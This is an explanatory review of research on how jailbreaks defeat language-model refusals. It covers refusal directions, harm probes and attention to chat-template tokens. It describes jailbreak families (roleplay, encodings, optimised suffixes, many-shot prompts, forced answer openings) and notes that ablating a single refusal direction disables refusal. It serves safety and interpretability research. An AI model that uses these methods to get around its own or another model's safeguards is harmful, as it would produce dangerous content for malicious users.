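# Semantic drift in jailbreaks: whether a language model loses, re-encodes or ignores harmful intent

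## What happens inside a model when it refuses a harmful request?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or an edit to the conversation, that gets a language model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud, and a jailbreak defeats that training without changing the model. Successful jailbreaks all get the model to answer, but they may work differently inside it. One explanation is that the request undergoes semantic drift, meaning that the model's internal representation of it ends up further from the original harmful meaning than if the user had asked plainly. Other explanations are that the harmful meaning survives and the refusal fails for a different reason. Choosing between these explanations requires measuring the model's internal state, and interpreting the measurements requires knowing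 what happens during an ordinary refusal.

### From the request to "I'm sorry"

Suppose a user types "Write a phishing email." into Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small open model with 24 layers. Software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It also wraps the sentence in a chat template, fixed text that marks whose turn it is and that the user normally doesn't see. Qwen's template opens the user's turn with a marker. After the user's full stop, it adds a marker that closes the turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

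The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers in order. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

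Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The first addition is attention, which brings in information from other tokens, weighting some more than others. The second comes from a small network, the MLP, that works on each token's vector separately. Researchers call each token's running vector the residual stream, because every layer reads it, adds to it and passes it on. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation.

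The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at token $i$ covers only that token and the ones before it, so at "phishing" the model cannot yet access the word "email". The full stop is the first position where attention can cover the whole instruction. The template tokens after it can use both the instruction and whatever the model has computed at the full stop.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the prompt's final line break into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Qwen's chat models tend to begin refusals with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so when the request is harmful, much of the probability falls on the tokens that start those phrases. The model outputs "I", appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it has written "I'm sorry". The model refuses by assigning a high probability to these opening words, without a separate refusal step.

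Two positions in the prompt therefore need names. The request end is the last token of the user's instruction, here the full stop (several papers write $t_{\text{inst}}$). The answer start is the run of template tokens between the instruction and the model's answer ($t_{\text{post-inst}}$), though some papers use $t_{\text{post-inst}}$ for only the last of these tokens.

The request end matters because it is the earliest point at which the model could have registered what the user wants, and the answer start matters because refusal seems to take shape there, at least in part. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two positions. In an online summary, Zhao and colleagues explain that they did so because chat models refused harmful instructions much less often when they removed the template tokens after the instruction. *Why Safeguarded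 Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that decisions about safety rely heavily on information gathered in the template region across a range of safety-trained models. Measuring at only one position could miss either the recognition of harm or the failure to act on it.

### Directions, projections and probes

A vector of a few thousand numbers is not something a person can read. Researchers get around this with the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that an activation extends further along the direction for "harmful" the more strongly the model represents harm. The usual way to find such a direction is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, average each set, and subtract:

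$$v = \mathrm{normalise}\left(\text{mean harmful activation} - \text{mean harmless activation}\right)$$

Normalising scales the result to length 1, so only its direction matters. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts.

The projection $h \cdot v$ measures how far a new activation $h$ lies along the direction $v$. It is a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the harmful mean is (4, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, −1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean projects to 4.8 and the harmless mean to −0.2. A new request with activation (3, 2) projects to 3.4, much closer to the harmful mean. If a jailbreak version of the same request projected to 0.5, it would look nearly harmless along this direction, though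 it might still differ from harmless requests along others. Many papers instead report cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of $h$ and so always lies between −1 and 1.

A difference of means captures everything that separates the two sets of prompts, including unintended differences. The template tokens are the same in every prompt, so differences between activations there come almost entirely from what attention has carried over from the instruction. At the end of the request, the token itself varies, since one instruction may end in a full stop and another in a question mark or a noun. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of the instruction's last token accounted for the projections onto the harm direction at that position. Comparing only prompts with the same last token avoids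 the problem, and after a correction of this kind, the harm readings of models from the same training recipe agreed about as well as their refusal readings did. Still, a raw projection at the end of the request is weaker evidence than it appears, especially since many jailbreaks change how the prompt ends.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on activations. It computes $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts "harmful" if the result is above zero. This looks like a projection with a constant added, but training sets $w$ and $b$ to minimise mistakes on labelled examples, whereas the difference of means uses only the two averages. A probe can therefore find a distinction that the averages obscure. It also has a threshold, and its accuracy can be measured on examples it has not seen, which makes it practical as a detector. *LLM Safety From Within*, by Jiao, Liu and colleagues, for example, uses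 probes on many internal layers to detect harmful content without changing the underlying model.

Because a probe is flexible, it may learn to detect the word "hack" instead of harmful intent if that word appears more often in the harmful training examples than in the harmless ones. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that good scores on data resembling the training set are often misleading for this reason, and that both probes and directions need to be tested on data with different wording. This matters for jailbreaks because they change the wording of a request while keeping its aim.

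Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in an activation, not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, editing activations while the model processes a prompt and checking whether its behaviour changes. The simplest edits add a direction to the residual stream or remove it by subtracting each activation's component along that direction. If refusals appear or disappear as a result, the direction plays some causal role in refusal.

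### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues applied these tools to refusal in 2024, and much of the later research builds on their findings. They tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They drew harmful instructions from existing safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, using 128 of each to compute directions and 32 of each for validation.

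For each model, "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. Qwen 1.8B has 24 layers and five such tokens, which gives 120 candidate directions. The paper selected the direction whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful instructions, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and removing it barely changed the response to them. It excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the word "I". The selected direction came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models and from a slightly earlier one in the other four.

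Arditi and colleagues first tested removing the direction on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The unedited models refused nearly all of them, but after the edit they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently. Adding the direction raised refusal rates on 100 harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. The experiments are strong evidence that this direction controls refusal in these models.

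What the direction represents is less clear. The paper calls its result an existence proof and allows that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger". The experiment could hardly settle this, because the models refused nearly every harmful instruction and answered nearly every harmless one, so the two sets differed in both harmfulness and refusal. Later researchers have tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, while Zhao and colleagues identify a separate harmfulness direction at the end of the request.

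More than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found several that control refusal independently of one another, and whole cones of directions that all control it. Yet Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, report that removing the single difference-of-means direction was still enough to disable refusal in four models.

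All of these results depend on how researchers count refusals. One method searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A quicker method doesn't need the answer and adds up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal. A third has another model judge whether the answer is harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts it counts as harmful compliance. The methods can disagree. Arditi and colleagues show an edited Qwen 72B that began with a stock refusal and then supplied harmful content anyway. They also show an edited Llama 3 70B that, when asked to prove the Earth is flat, used no refusal phrase but explained that it is round. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that phrase matching is even less reliable for models that reason at length before answering.

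### The main families of jailbreak

Jailbreaks reach the same outcome by very different means, and the experiments on them usually compare a few broad families:

- Persona and roleplay prompts ask the model to answer as a character or within a fiction.
- Persuasive rewriting keeps the aim of the request but presents it as reasonable or legitimate.
- Encoding and code attacks disguise the surface of the request, for instance through a cipher, another language or a programming task.
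- Optimised suffixes are strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that an automatic search has found and that follow the request. In the one model where Arditi and colleagues studied such a suffix, it drew attention away from the instruction.
- Many-example prompts fill the context with examples of compliance before the real request.
- Forced answer openings supply the first words of a compliant answer, which the model then continues.

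Jailbreak families differ in where they act between the request and the "I'm sorry". A persona, a rewrite, a disguise or a suffix changes the text of the user's turn, so it can alter the activations both at the end of the request and at the start of the answer. If it adds text after the original request, the end of the request also moves to a new token, and a researcher has to decide which position to compare with the plain request.

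A forced opening cannot do any of this, because it comes after the template tokens and attention runs only backwards. Every activation at the request end and the answer start is therefore the same as for the plain request, and any signal of harm or refusal at those positions is still there when the model complies. The forced opening instead changes the text from which the model continues, and safety training seems to be weak at that point. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that refusals typically begin within the first 20 tokens of an answer. In its own test on 100 harmful instructions, the attack success rate rose with the length of the forced opening.

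## What would it mean for harmful intent to be lost, re-encoded or ignored?

Forcing a model to begin its answer with particular words does not change its activations on the prompt, so semantic drift in the prompt cannot explain why this jailbreak works. Most other jailbreaks do change those activations. Researchers often call this "drift", but they use the word for several different changes, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

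### Four meanings of "semantic drift"

A model's activations move as it builds up the meaning of a request layer by layer, so some drift is normal and not in itself a sign of failure. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked this movement on 500 prompts drawn at random from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and benign prompts. In every model tested, the average projection of harmful prompts onto the harm direction rose from layer 8 to layer 32, while that of benign prompts stayed within one standard deviation of zero. Activations therefore normally move towards the harm direction when a request is harmful, though a jailbreak might flatten that rise.

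Drift can also mean the distance between the model's internal representations of a jailbreak and of the plain request it came from, measured at the same layer and position. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats the edit as a continuous path from the plain request's input vectors to the jailbreak's. The attack succeeds if the path moves the model's internal signal from a region associated with refusal to one associated with answering. The path must also preserve the harmful meaning, since the answer would otherwise be harmless, so drift here is a change in the refusal signal rather than in the meaning.

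A request's representation can also shift as text accumulates before it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) placed a growing number of adversarial examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the activation at the final token. With one example, the activations clustered in the harmful region and the model refused, but as more examples were added, the clusters moved steadily towards the benign region. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar shift for Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns, when the model sees the earlier turns as well as the last one. Both plots reduce several thousand dimensions to two, so they show that the request looks less harmful along those two axes but not whether it does along others. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses "drift" for the opposite movement,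 in which hidden states start near the benign region and approach the harmful one as the model writes its answer.

Finally, the prompt itself can drift. An attacker who rewrites a request to disguise it may end up asking for something else. In that case, the model may have interpreted the prompt correctly and answered the question it received.

### Answers to a different question

This last kind of drift inflates attack success rates. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) guarded against it in *Jailbroken* by counting an attack as successful only if the model gave an on-topic answer to the original request. They labelled an answer "unclear" if it was neither a refusal nor on topic, for instance if the model explained how to make a bath bomb when the original request was about a bomb.

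Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* that many automated judges check only whether the answer is harmful. In one of their examples, a request about physical assault produced harmful text about "assault on the internet", which earlier judges counted as a success. Liu and colleagues sort answers into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. Through manual analysis, they found that a widely used GPT-4 judging method overestimated the success rate by 27% on average.

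Newer judges try to tie the answer to the original question. *JailMeter* (2026) filters out "jailbreak noise", material in the answer that comes from the attack and is irrelevant to that question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes two others. JailbreakRadar counts an attack as successful only if the answer is relevant to the original question, and JADES splits the question into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, also check each step of an answer against web sources. On three of four benchmarks, they reclassified 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled successes as invalid. Only some of these can be drift, since an answer may address the right question but get the facts wrong.

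These errors matter for research on activations as well as for rankings of attacks. If a rewritten prompt asks for something harmless, a low harm reading from the model's activations is correct, but counting the attempt as a successful jailbreak wrongly suggests that the attack hid the harm from the model.

### Lost, re-encoded or unenforced

Suppose instead that the jailbreak keeps its aim and the model complies. The harmful meaning may be lost, so that nobody could recover it from the model's activations. It may be re-encoded in a direction, layer or position that the refusal mechanism does not read. Or it may be present in its usual form, but the model does not refuse (unenforced recognition).

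A model almost never loses harmful intent in the literal sense, because the prompt containing the harmful request can in principle be recovered from the model's activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. They found no exceptions in about five billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. Their algorithm also recovered 100 prompts without error from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the same theorem, which implies that only one input fits a given set of activations, and the difficulty is computing that input efficiently.

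It is more useful to call harmful intent "lost" when the activations no longer carry it in any form that the model's later layers could use, even if an outsider could still recover it. For example, if a request is written in a cipher that the model never learned, the activations still determine every character. An outsider with the key could work out what the user wants, but the model has not. Researchers approximate this definition by using only simple probes, so a finding of loss depends on which probes they tried.

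A model can represent the content of a request without representing the request as harmful. If a jailbreak produces a detailed and accurate answer to the original request, the model must have kept the content, but it may have lost the representation of harm. For example, it might represent a phishing email as an ordinary writing task. Claims that jailbreaks make requests "look harmless" are best understood as claims about this narrower loss.

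The outcomes call for different repairs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Unread or Unenforced?* about content guards, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts for a chat model. They argue that if a guard never recovered the harmful content, further training on its verdicts cannot help, because a better decision rule would have nothing to act on. If the guard recovered the content but still returned "safe", such training is the right remedy. They label cases "unmeasured" when their probe is too unreliable to show whether the guard decoded the content. Counting those cases as "not decoded" would report a failure that nobody had observed.

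### How an attack could get there

"Lost", "re-encoded" and "unenforced" describe what happens to the harmful meaning. Researchers have proposed four explanations of how an attack causes these outcomes, and some explanations fit more than one outcome.

On the drift account, new wording or context moves the representation of the request towards a harmless meaning. The harm reading falls, and the refusal mechanism has little to respond to.

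According to the obfuscation account, a disguise such as a code or another language prevents the model from forming its usual representation of the request as harmful. If the model cannot decode the disguise, the harmful meaning is lost or, more precisely, never forms. If the model decodes it well enough to answer, the meaning may be represented somewhere the refusal mechanism does not detect it.

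On the distraction account, the model represents the request as harmful in the normal way, but other text takes up the attention that would have carried this information to the start of the answer. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) supports a version of this account for optimised suffixes, finding that they suppress the representation of the instruction. It contrasts this finding with earlier reports that jailbreaks shift activations at the last template token away from harmfulness-related directions. Both findings may describe the same event, since a position that receives less information from a harmful instruction should also look less harmful.

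Direct suppression produces unenforced recognition because it weakens the model's usual refusal without changing its recognition of harm. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) report such a pattern in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, where the internal contrast between harmful and benign requests stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the answer. They also note that Arditi and colleagues' adversarial suffixes both suppressed the refusal direction and redirected attention, so one attack can fit two accounts.

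Wei and colleagues had already proposed two explanations based on how models are trained. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt can tell the model to begin its answer in a cheerful, compliant way, and refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text. When the researchers changed the requested opening to a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers. The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may follow instructions in an encoding that its safety training did not cover.

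Competing objectives fit direct suppression most naturally, and mismatched generalisation fits obfuscation, but the match is loose. Wei and colleagues' examples of mismatched generalisation include long runs of unrelated requests, which belong under distraction. The researchers also worked only through a chat interface, so they could not see the activations. Their description, "the model responds, but without safety considerations", fits both a model that never represented the harm and one that represented it in an unusual form.

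### One low score, four causes

An invented example shows how different failures can produce the same measurement. Suppose the activation at the end of the request has two entries, and the refusal mechanism reads harm along the direction (1, 0). Attention carries that reading to the start of the answer, where later layers turn it into a refusal score. The model refuses if the score is at least 0.5. The plain request has the activation (0.9, 0), and attention carries the full reading, so the score is 0.9 and the model refuses.

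Now consider four jailbreaks of the same request:

- Missing harm: the activation is (0.1, 0), so the reading and the refusal score are both 0.1.
- Relocated harm: the activation is (0.1, 0.9). The reading along (1, 0) is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, although a probe along (0, 1) would read 0.9.
- Blocked harm: the activation is still (0.9, 0) and attention carries the full 0.9 to the answer start, but the later layers pass on only a ninth of it. The refusal score is 0.1.
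- Diluted harm: the activation is still (0.9, 0), but the harmful tokens receive a tenth of the attention and the rest goes to tokens with a reading of zero. The refusal score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

All four scores fall well below 0.5, so the model complies each time. A probe along (1, 0) at the end of the request gives 0.9 for blocked and diluted harm and 0.1 for missing and relocated harm. The probe narrows the possibilities, but it would misclassify relocated harm as lost.

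Interventions can separate the four cases if they act in the right place. Adding 0.8 to the refusal score at the answer start lifts all four to about 0.9, which confirms that the score controls refusal but doesn't explain why it was low. Adding 0.8 along (1, 0) at the request end restores refusal for missing and relocated harm, but diluted harm rises only to 1.7 × 0.1 = 0.17 and blocked harm to 1.7 ÷ 9, or about 0.19. Returning attention to its normal pattern restores refusal only for diluted harm. To pick out relocated harm, an experimenter could copy the second entry of the activation into the first. The model then refuses when harm is relocated, because (0.1, 0.9) becomes (0.9, 0.9), but not when it is missing, because (0.1, 0) becomes (0, 0).

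When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the contrast that roleplay had removed at the start of the answer, refusals returned. By itself, that result would fit all four cases, but they also measured a strong contrast at the request, which counts against missing or relocated harm.

### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account, in its simplest form, predicts for a jailbreak that keeps the aim of the original request. Obfuscation has two rows because its predictions depend on whether the model undoes the disguise.

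| Account | Harm probe at request end | Refusal projection at answer start | Later layers | Generated answer | Intervention that restores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards harmless meaning | Low | Low | Harm reading stays low | On topic if only the harm reading has gone; otherwise harmless or off topic | Raising the harm reading at the request end brings refusal back |
| Obfuscation, disguise not undone | Low | Low | Neither content nor harm appears | Confused, or about the surface text | Decoding the request beforehand brings refusal back |
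| Obfuscation, disguise undone | Low along the usual direction, high along another | Low | Harmful meaning may appear late or in another direction | On topic | Moving the meaning onto the usual direction brings refusal back |
| Distraction | High at the request's own tokens | Low | Little of the harm reading reaches the answer start | On topic | Restoring attention to the request brings refusal back |
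| Direct suppression | High | Low | Harm reading stays high while refusal weakens | On topic | Raising the refusal projection works; raising the harm reading does not |

Every row has a low refusal projection, so that measurement alone cannot distinguish the accounts. The harm probe is more helpful, but the position of the added text complicates its interpretation. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so a suffix cannot change the activations of the request before it. Distracting text placed before the request can change them, and might also lower the harm reading at the end of the request, as drift would.

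Attacks do not always match a row of the table. Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack lowered the refusal reading in the prompt and left the harm reading intact, as direct suppression predicts. A code attack lowered both, which fits obfuscation or drift. But PAIR, which rewrites the request, pushed the harm reading below zero while activating the refusal direction, and none of the accounts predicts that combination.

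### What a probe can and cannot settle

Much therefore depends on the harm probe, which can mislead in both directions.

A probe may fail because it learned the wrong thing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven chat models. Accuracy exceeded 98% on data like the training data but fell sharply on unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Chat models ordinarily refuse plain requests like these, so the fault is more likely in the probe. Wang and colleagues found that the probes relied on trigger words and habits of phrasing. When they replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, such as by changing a question about a bomb to one about bread, the probes still classified most of the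 requests as malicious. If a probe like this detects no harm in a jailbreak, that is poor evidence that the model has lost the harmful intent.

Using a more powerful probe creates the opposite problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that a model's activations preserve the whole prompt. A strong enough probe could therefore decipher the unreadable cipher itself and find the harmful intent.

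Hewitt and Liang check a probe by training the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word has a random label that the probe can only memorise. They tried this with parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A small neural network labelled 97.3% of words correctly on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task was much better evidence about ELMo than the neural network's, because the linear probe was less able to memorise labels.

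Even when a well-controlled probe detects a property, the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that removed such properties from a model's activations. Removing a property that probes detected with high accuracy did not always reduce the model's performance much, which suggests that the model had not always relied on it.

In a jailbreak, a high score from a probe for harmful requests does not predict whether the model will comply or refuse. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. The probe for harmful requests scored it at 0.998, a probe for unsafe responses scored it at 0.069, and the model refused. The harmful-request score could have been just as high if the model had complied.

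The probe for unsafe responses also distinguished harmful requests that led to safe answers from those that led to unsafe ones, with a score of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activations at the end of the prompt thus contain more information about what the model will do than just whether the request is harmful.

Loss is the hardest of the three outcomes to establish. To show re-encoding, a researcher needs to find only one new direction that encodes the harmful meaning and restores refusal once the refusal mechanism can use it. Loss means that no such direction exists, so evidence for it builds only gradually, as simple probes of different kinds fail at different layers and positions.

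## Do jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless to the model?

If jailbreaks work by semantic drift, a successful one should look less harmful to the model than the plain request behind it. Successful attempts should also move further from that request in the model's internal representations than failed ones. Most studies that have looked for this movement have found some, but they disagree about its direction and whether it occurs in every jailbreak.

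### How far successful jailbreaks move

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, measured the movement on a scale from harmful to harmless. They began with 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in similar wording, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture precious moments on a family trip. For each question, they recorded the model's last hidden state at the last input token. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and kept the top two. In Llama 2 7B, these two directions captured about half of the variation, and the difference between the harmful and harmless groups accounted for 86% of that half.

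On this two-dimensional map, $c_r$ is the centre of the harmful questions and $c_a$ the centre of the harmless ones. Lin and colleagues call the line from one to the other the acceptance direction:

$$e_a = \frac{c_a - c_r}{\lVert c_a - c_r \rVert}$$

They then ran three automatic attacks on 100 requests from AdvBench. GCG adds an optimised suffix, AutoDAN evolves the whole prompt, and PAIR has a second model rewrite the request. The table gives the average distance from the harmless centre, measured along the acceptance direction, for GCG and PAIR.

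| Model | Plain request | GCG, failed | GCG, succeeded | PAIR, failed | PAIR, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.5 | 39.0 | 31.7 | 15.7 | 17.2 |

In Llama 2 7B, successful suffixes moved the average request about halfway to the harmless centre, while failed ones moved it much less. In all three Llama models and for all three attacks, successful prompts ended closer to the harmless centre than failed ones. Some of these averages come from very few prompts, because PAIR succeeded on only six of the 100 requests in each Llama 2 model and AutoDAN on one in Llama 3 8B.

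Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, ran a broader study, with seven chat models, 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of the words, then took the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at the end of the request. In Vicuna 13B, the cosine similarity between a plain harmful request's activations and this direction rose steeply near the end of the request. Every type of successful jailbreak they examined had a lower similarity at that point than plain harmful requests did.

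Across the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the average falls in cosine similarity were at most about 0.5. They were largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. When Ball and colleagues built the direction from the average over all of a request's tokens instead of the last token, the falls shrank in every model except MPT 7B. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports a related pattern in five models under seven attack strategies, in which misleading harm readings correlated strongly with shifts in the circuits that contribute to jailbreaks.

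So the correlation is fairly widespread. But Ball and colleagues measured the falls only on successful jailbreaks, so their averages cannot show whether failed attempts produced smaller falls. Lin and colleagues compared successes with failures, but they measured activations near the point where the model chooses its first word. Those activations may reflect the coming refusal as much as the harm in the request, and neither the acceptance direction nor Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction can separate the two.

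### Movement without success, and success without movement

Some of Lin and colleagues' distances are also evidence against a simple drift account. In Llama 2 7B, failed PAIR prompts averaged 37.5 from the harmless centre, closer than successful GCG prompts at 45.5. If distance alone decided whether the model refused, these PAIR prompts should have been more likely to succeed than the GCG prompts. Some may have failed because rewriting changed what they asked for, since Lin and colleagues counted unrelated answers as failures. Others may fit the pattern Chua and colleagues found, in which PAIR lowered the harm reading but still activated the refusal direction.

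Vicuna 7B is harder to explain this way. Its plain harmful requests already lay slightly closer to the harmless centre than to the harmful one, yet the model complied harmfully with fewer than 4% of plain AdvBench requests. Successful jailbreaks by all three methods lay further from the harmless centre than the plain requests did. GCG worked on 99 of 100 requests, even though it moved them, on average, away from the harmless centre.

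Ball and colleagues tested the same version of Vicuna 7B and did find lower harm readings, but they used a middle layer, a different harmfulness direction and mostly different attacks. Both results can be right, but then whether a jailbreak "looks harmless" to Vicuna depends on the layer and direction the researcher chooses.

In Gemma 7B, failed PAIR prompts lay closer to the harmless centre than successful ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this exception to weak safety training, which they say left the model poor at distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts. Yet Gemma complied with fewer than 5% of plain harmful requests in their own tests, so it must have had some way of distinguishing them. The difference may lie along directions that account for little of the overall variation, which PCA would largely miss.

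In Ball and colleagues' study, too, the two jailbreaks that lowered perceived harmfulness most, "distractors" and "poems", did not have the highest success rates. Both surround the harmful request with harmless writing tasks. In Vicuna 13B, poems succeeded 33% of the time and distractors 79%, compared with 97% for AIM, a persona attack that lowered perceived harmfulness less. In Qwen 1.5 14B, another persona attack succeeded on 96% of requests but lowered perceived harmfulness comparatively little.

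Distractors and poems both end with a harmless task, so the last token of the instruction belongs to that task, not the harmful request. A low reading there may partly reflect the harmless text just before it, even if the model registered the harm at earlier tokens. This makes the study's two largest falls the hardest to interpret as a change in the meaning of the request.

### Harmless, or merely unusual?

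Jailbreaks can move away from harmful requests without moving towards harmless ones. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* that earlier studies confused the two because they used too few prompts, often around 100. When they repeated one earlier analysis with 60 prompts of each kind, jailbreaks appeared close to benign prompts. With 500 of each, jailbreaks separated from both benign and harmful prompts. In another analysis, nearly all jailbreaks first fell on the benign side of a dividing line, but about half aligned with harmful prompts once they enlarged the benign and harmful samples to 5,000.

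Gao and colleagues analyzed 32,507 prompts on a single model, Vicuna 7B. The benign prompts came from Alpaca, the harmful ones from AdvBench and other safety datasets, and the jailbreaks from seven attack methods. The activations for harmful prompts clustered together, and they call the edge of this cluster the safety boundary. Successful jailbreaks lay mostly outside it, in regions of their own. At every layer, fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell within the harmful region.

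These maps come from multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a flat surface so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. Gao and colleagues chose it over PCA, which they say assumes that a straight line can separate the groups, and over t-SNE, which preserves small neighbourhoods but distorts the overall layout. Large gaps on the map are therefore more reliable, so if jailbreaks and harmful prompts form separate clusters there, their activations probably differ.

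The map doesn't show which features separate the prompts. An activation encodes length, style, language and subject as well as harm, and a prompt with an optimised suffix or a request drawn in ASCII art looks nothing like an ordinary question. A jailbreak could land far from the harmful cluster because of its unusual form, even if the model still represents it as harmful.

Overlap on a two-dimensional map is even weaker evidence, because two clouds of points can overlap completely when seen from above even if one floats directly over the other. Gao and colleagues conclude from their maps that no straight boundary separates harmful from benign activations in most layers, but one could exist in the full space, which has thousands more dimensions. Wang and colleagues' probes did separate the two kinds of request on familiar data.

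Gao and colleagues also tested the boundary by intervention. They took harmful prompts that Vicuna refused and shifted each activation $a$ by a distance $r$ in a random direction $\hat{u}$:

$$a \leftarrow a + r\hat{u}$$

With no shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the prompts. Resistance fell as $r$ grew, most steeply over a narrow range, which at the first layer was between 10 and 20. The researchers interpret this steep drop as the activation leaving the region where the model is sensitive to harm.

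This is causal evidence that shifting activations can weaken refusal, but not that they have to move toward the harmless region, because the shifts were random. Activations may only need to become unfamiliar, or a large random shift may disrupt processing in general. Noise can also make working jailbreaks less effective. Ball and colleagues found that steering with random vectors cut the success rate of such jailbreaks from 100% to between 57% and 71% in the four easily jailbroken models, sometimes because the answers no longer addressed the question.

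Gao and colleagues' defence, like their random shifts, suggests that many jailbreaks produce activations outside the range where refusal normally works. The defence pulls extreme activation values back towards each layer's average, without using a harmfulness direction, and it stopped over 98% of attacks on average. If jailbreaks only made requests look harmless, there would be no obvious reason for this correction to help.

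### One movement or several?

Jailbreaks might shift a model's activations in a similar direction even if they do not all move requests in among harmless ones. To test this, Ball and colleagues computed a vector for each type of jailbreak. They subtracted the activation of the plain request from that of its jailbreak version, at the last instruction token, and averaged the differences over 282 pairs. For the four easily jailbroken models, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of different attack types was between 0.49 and 0.66. The vectors were much less similar to a vector for happiness and one for translation into Italian, which was ineffective as a jailbreak, although the contrast was weaker in MPT 7B.

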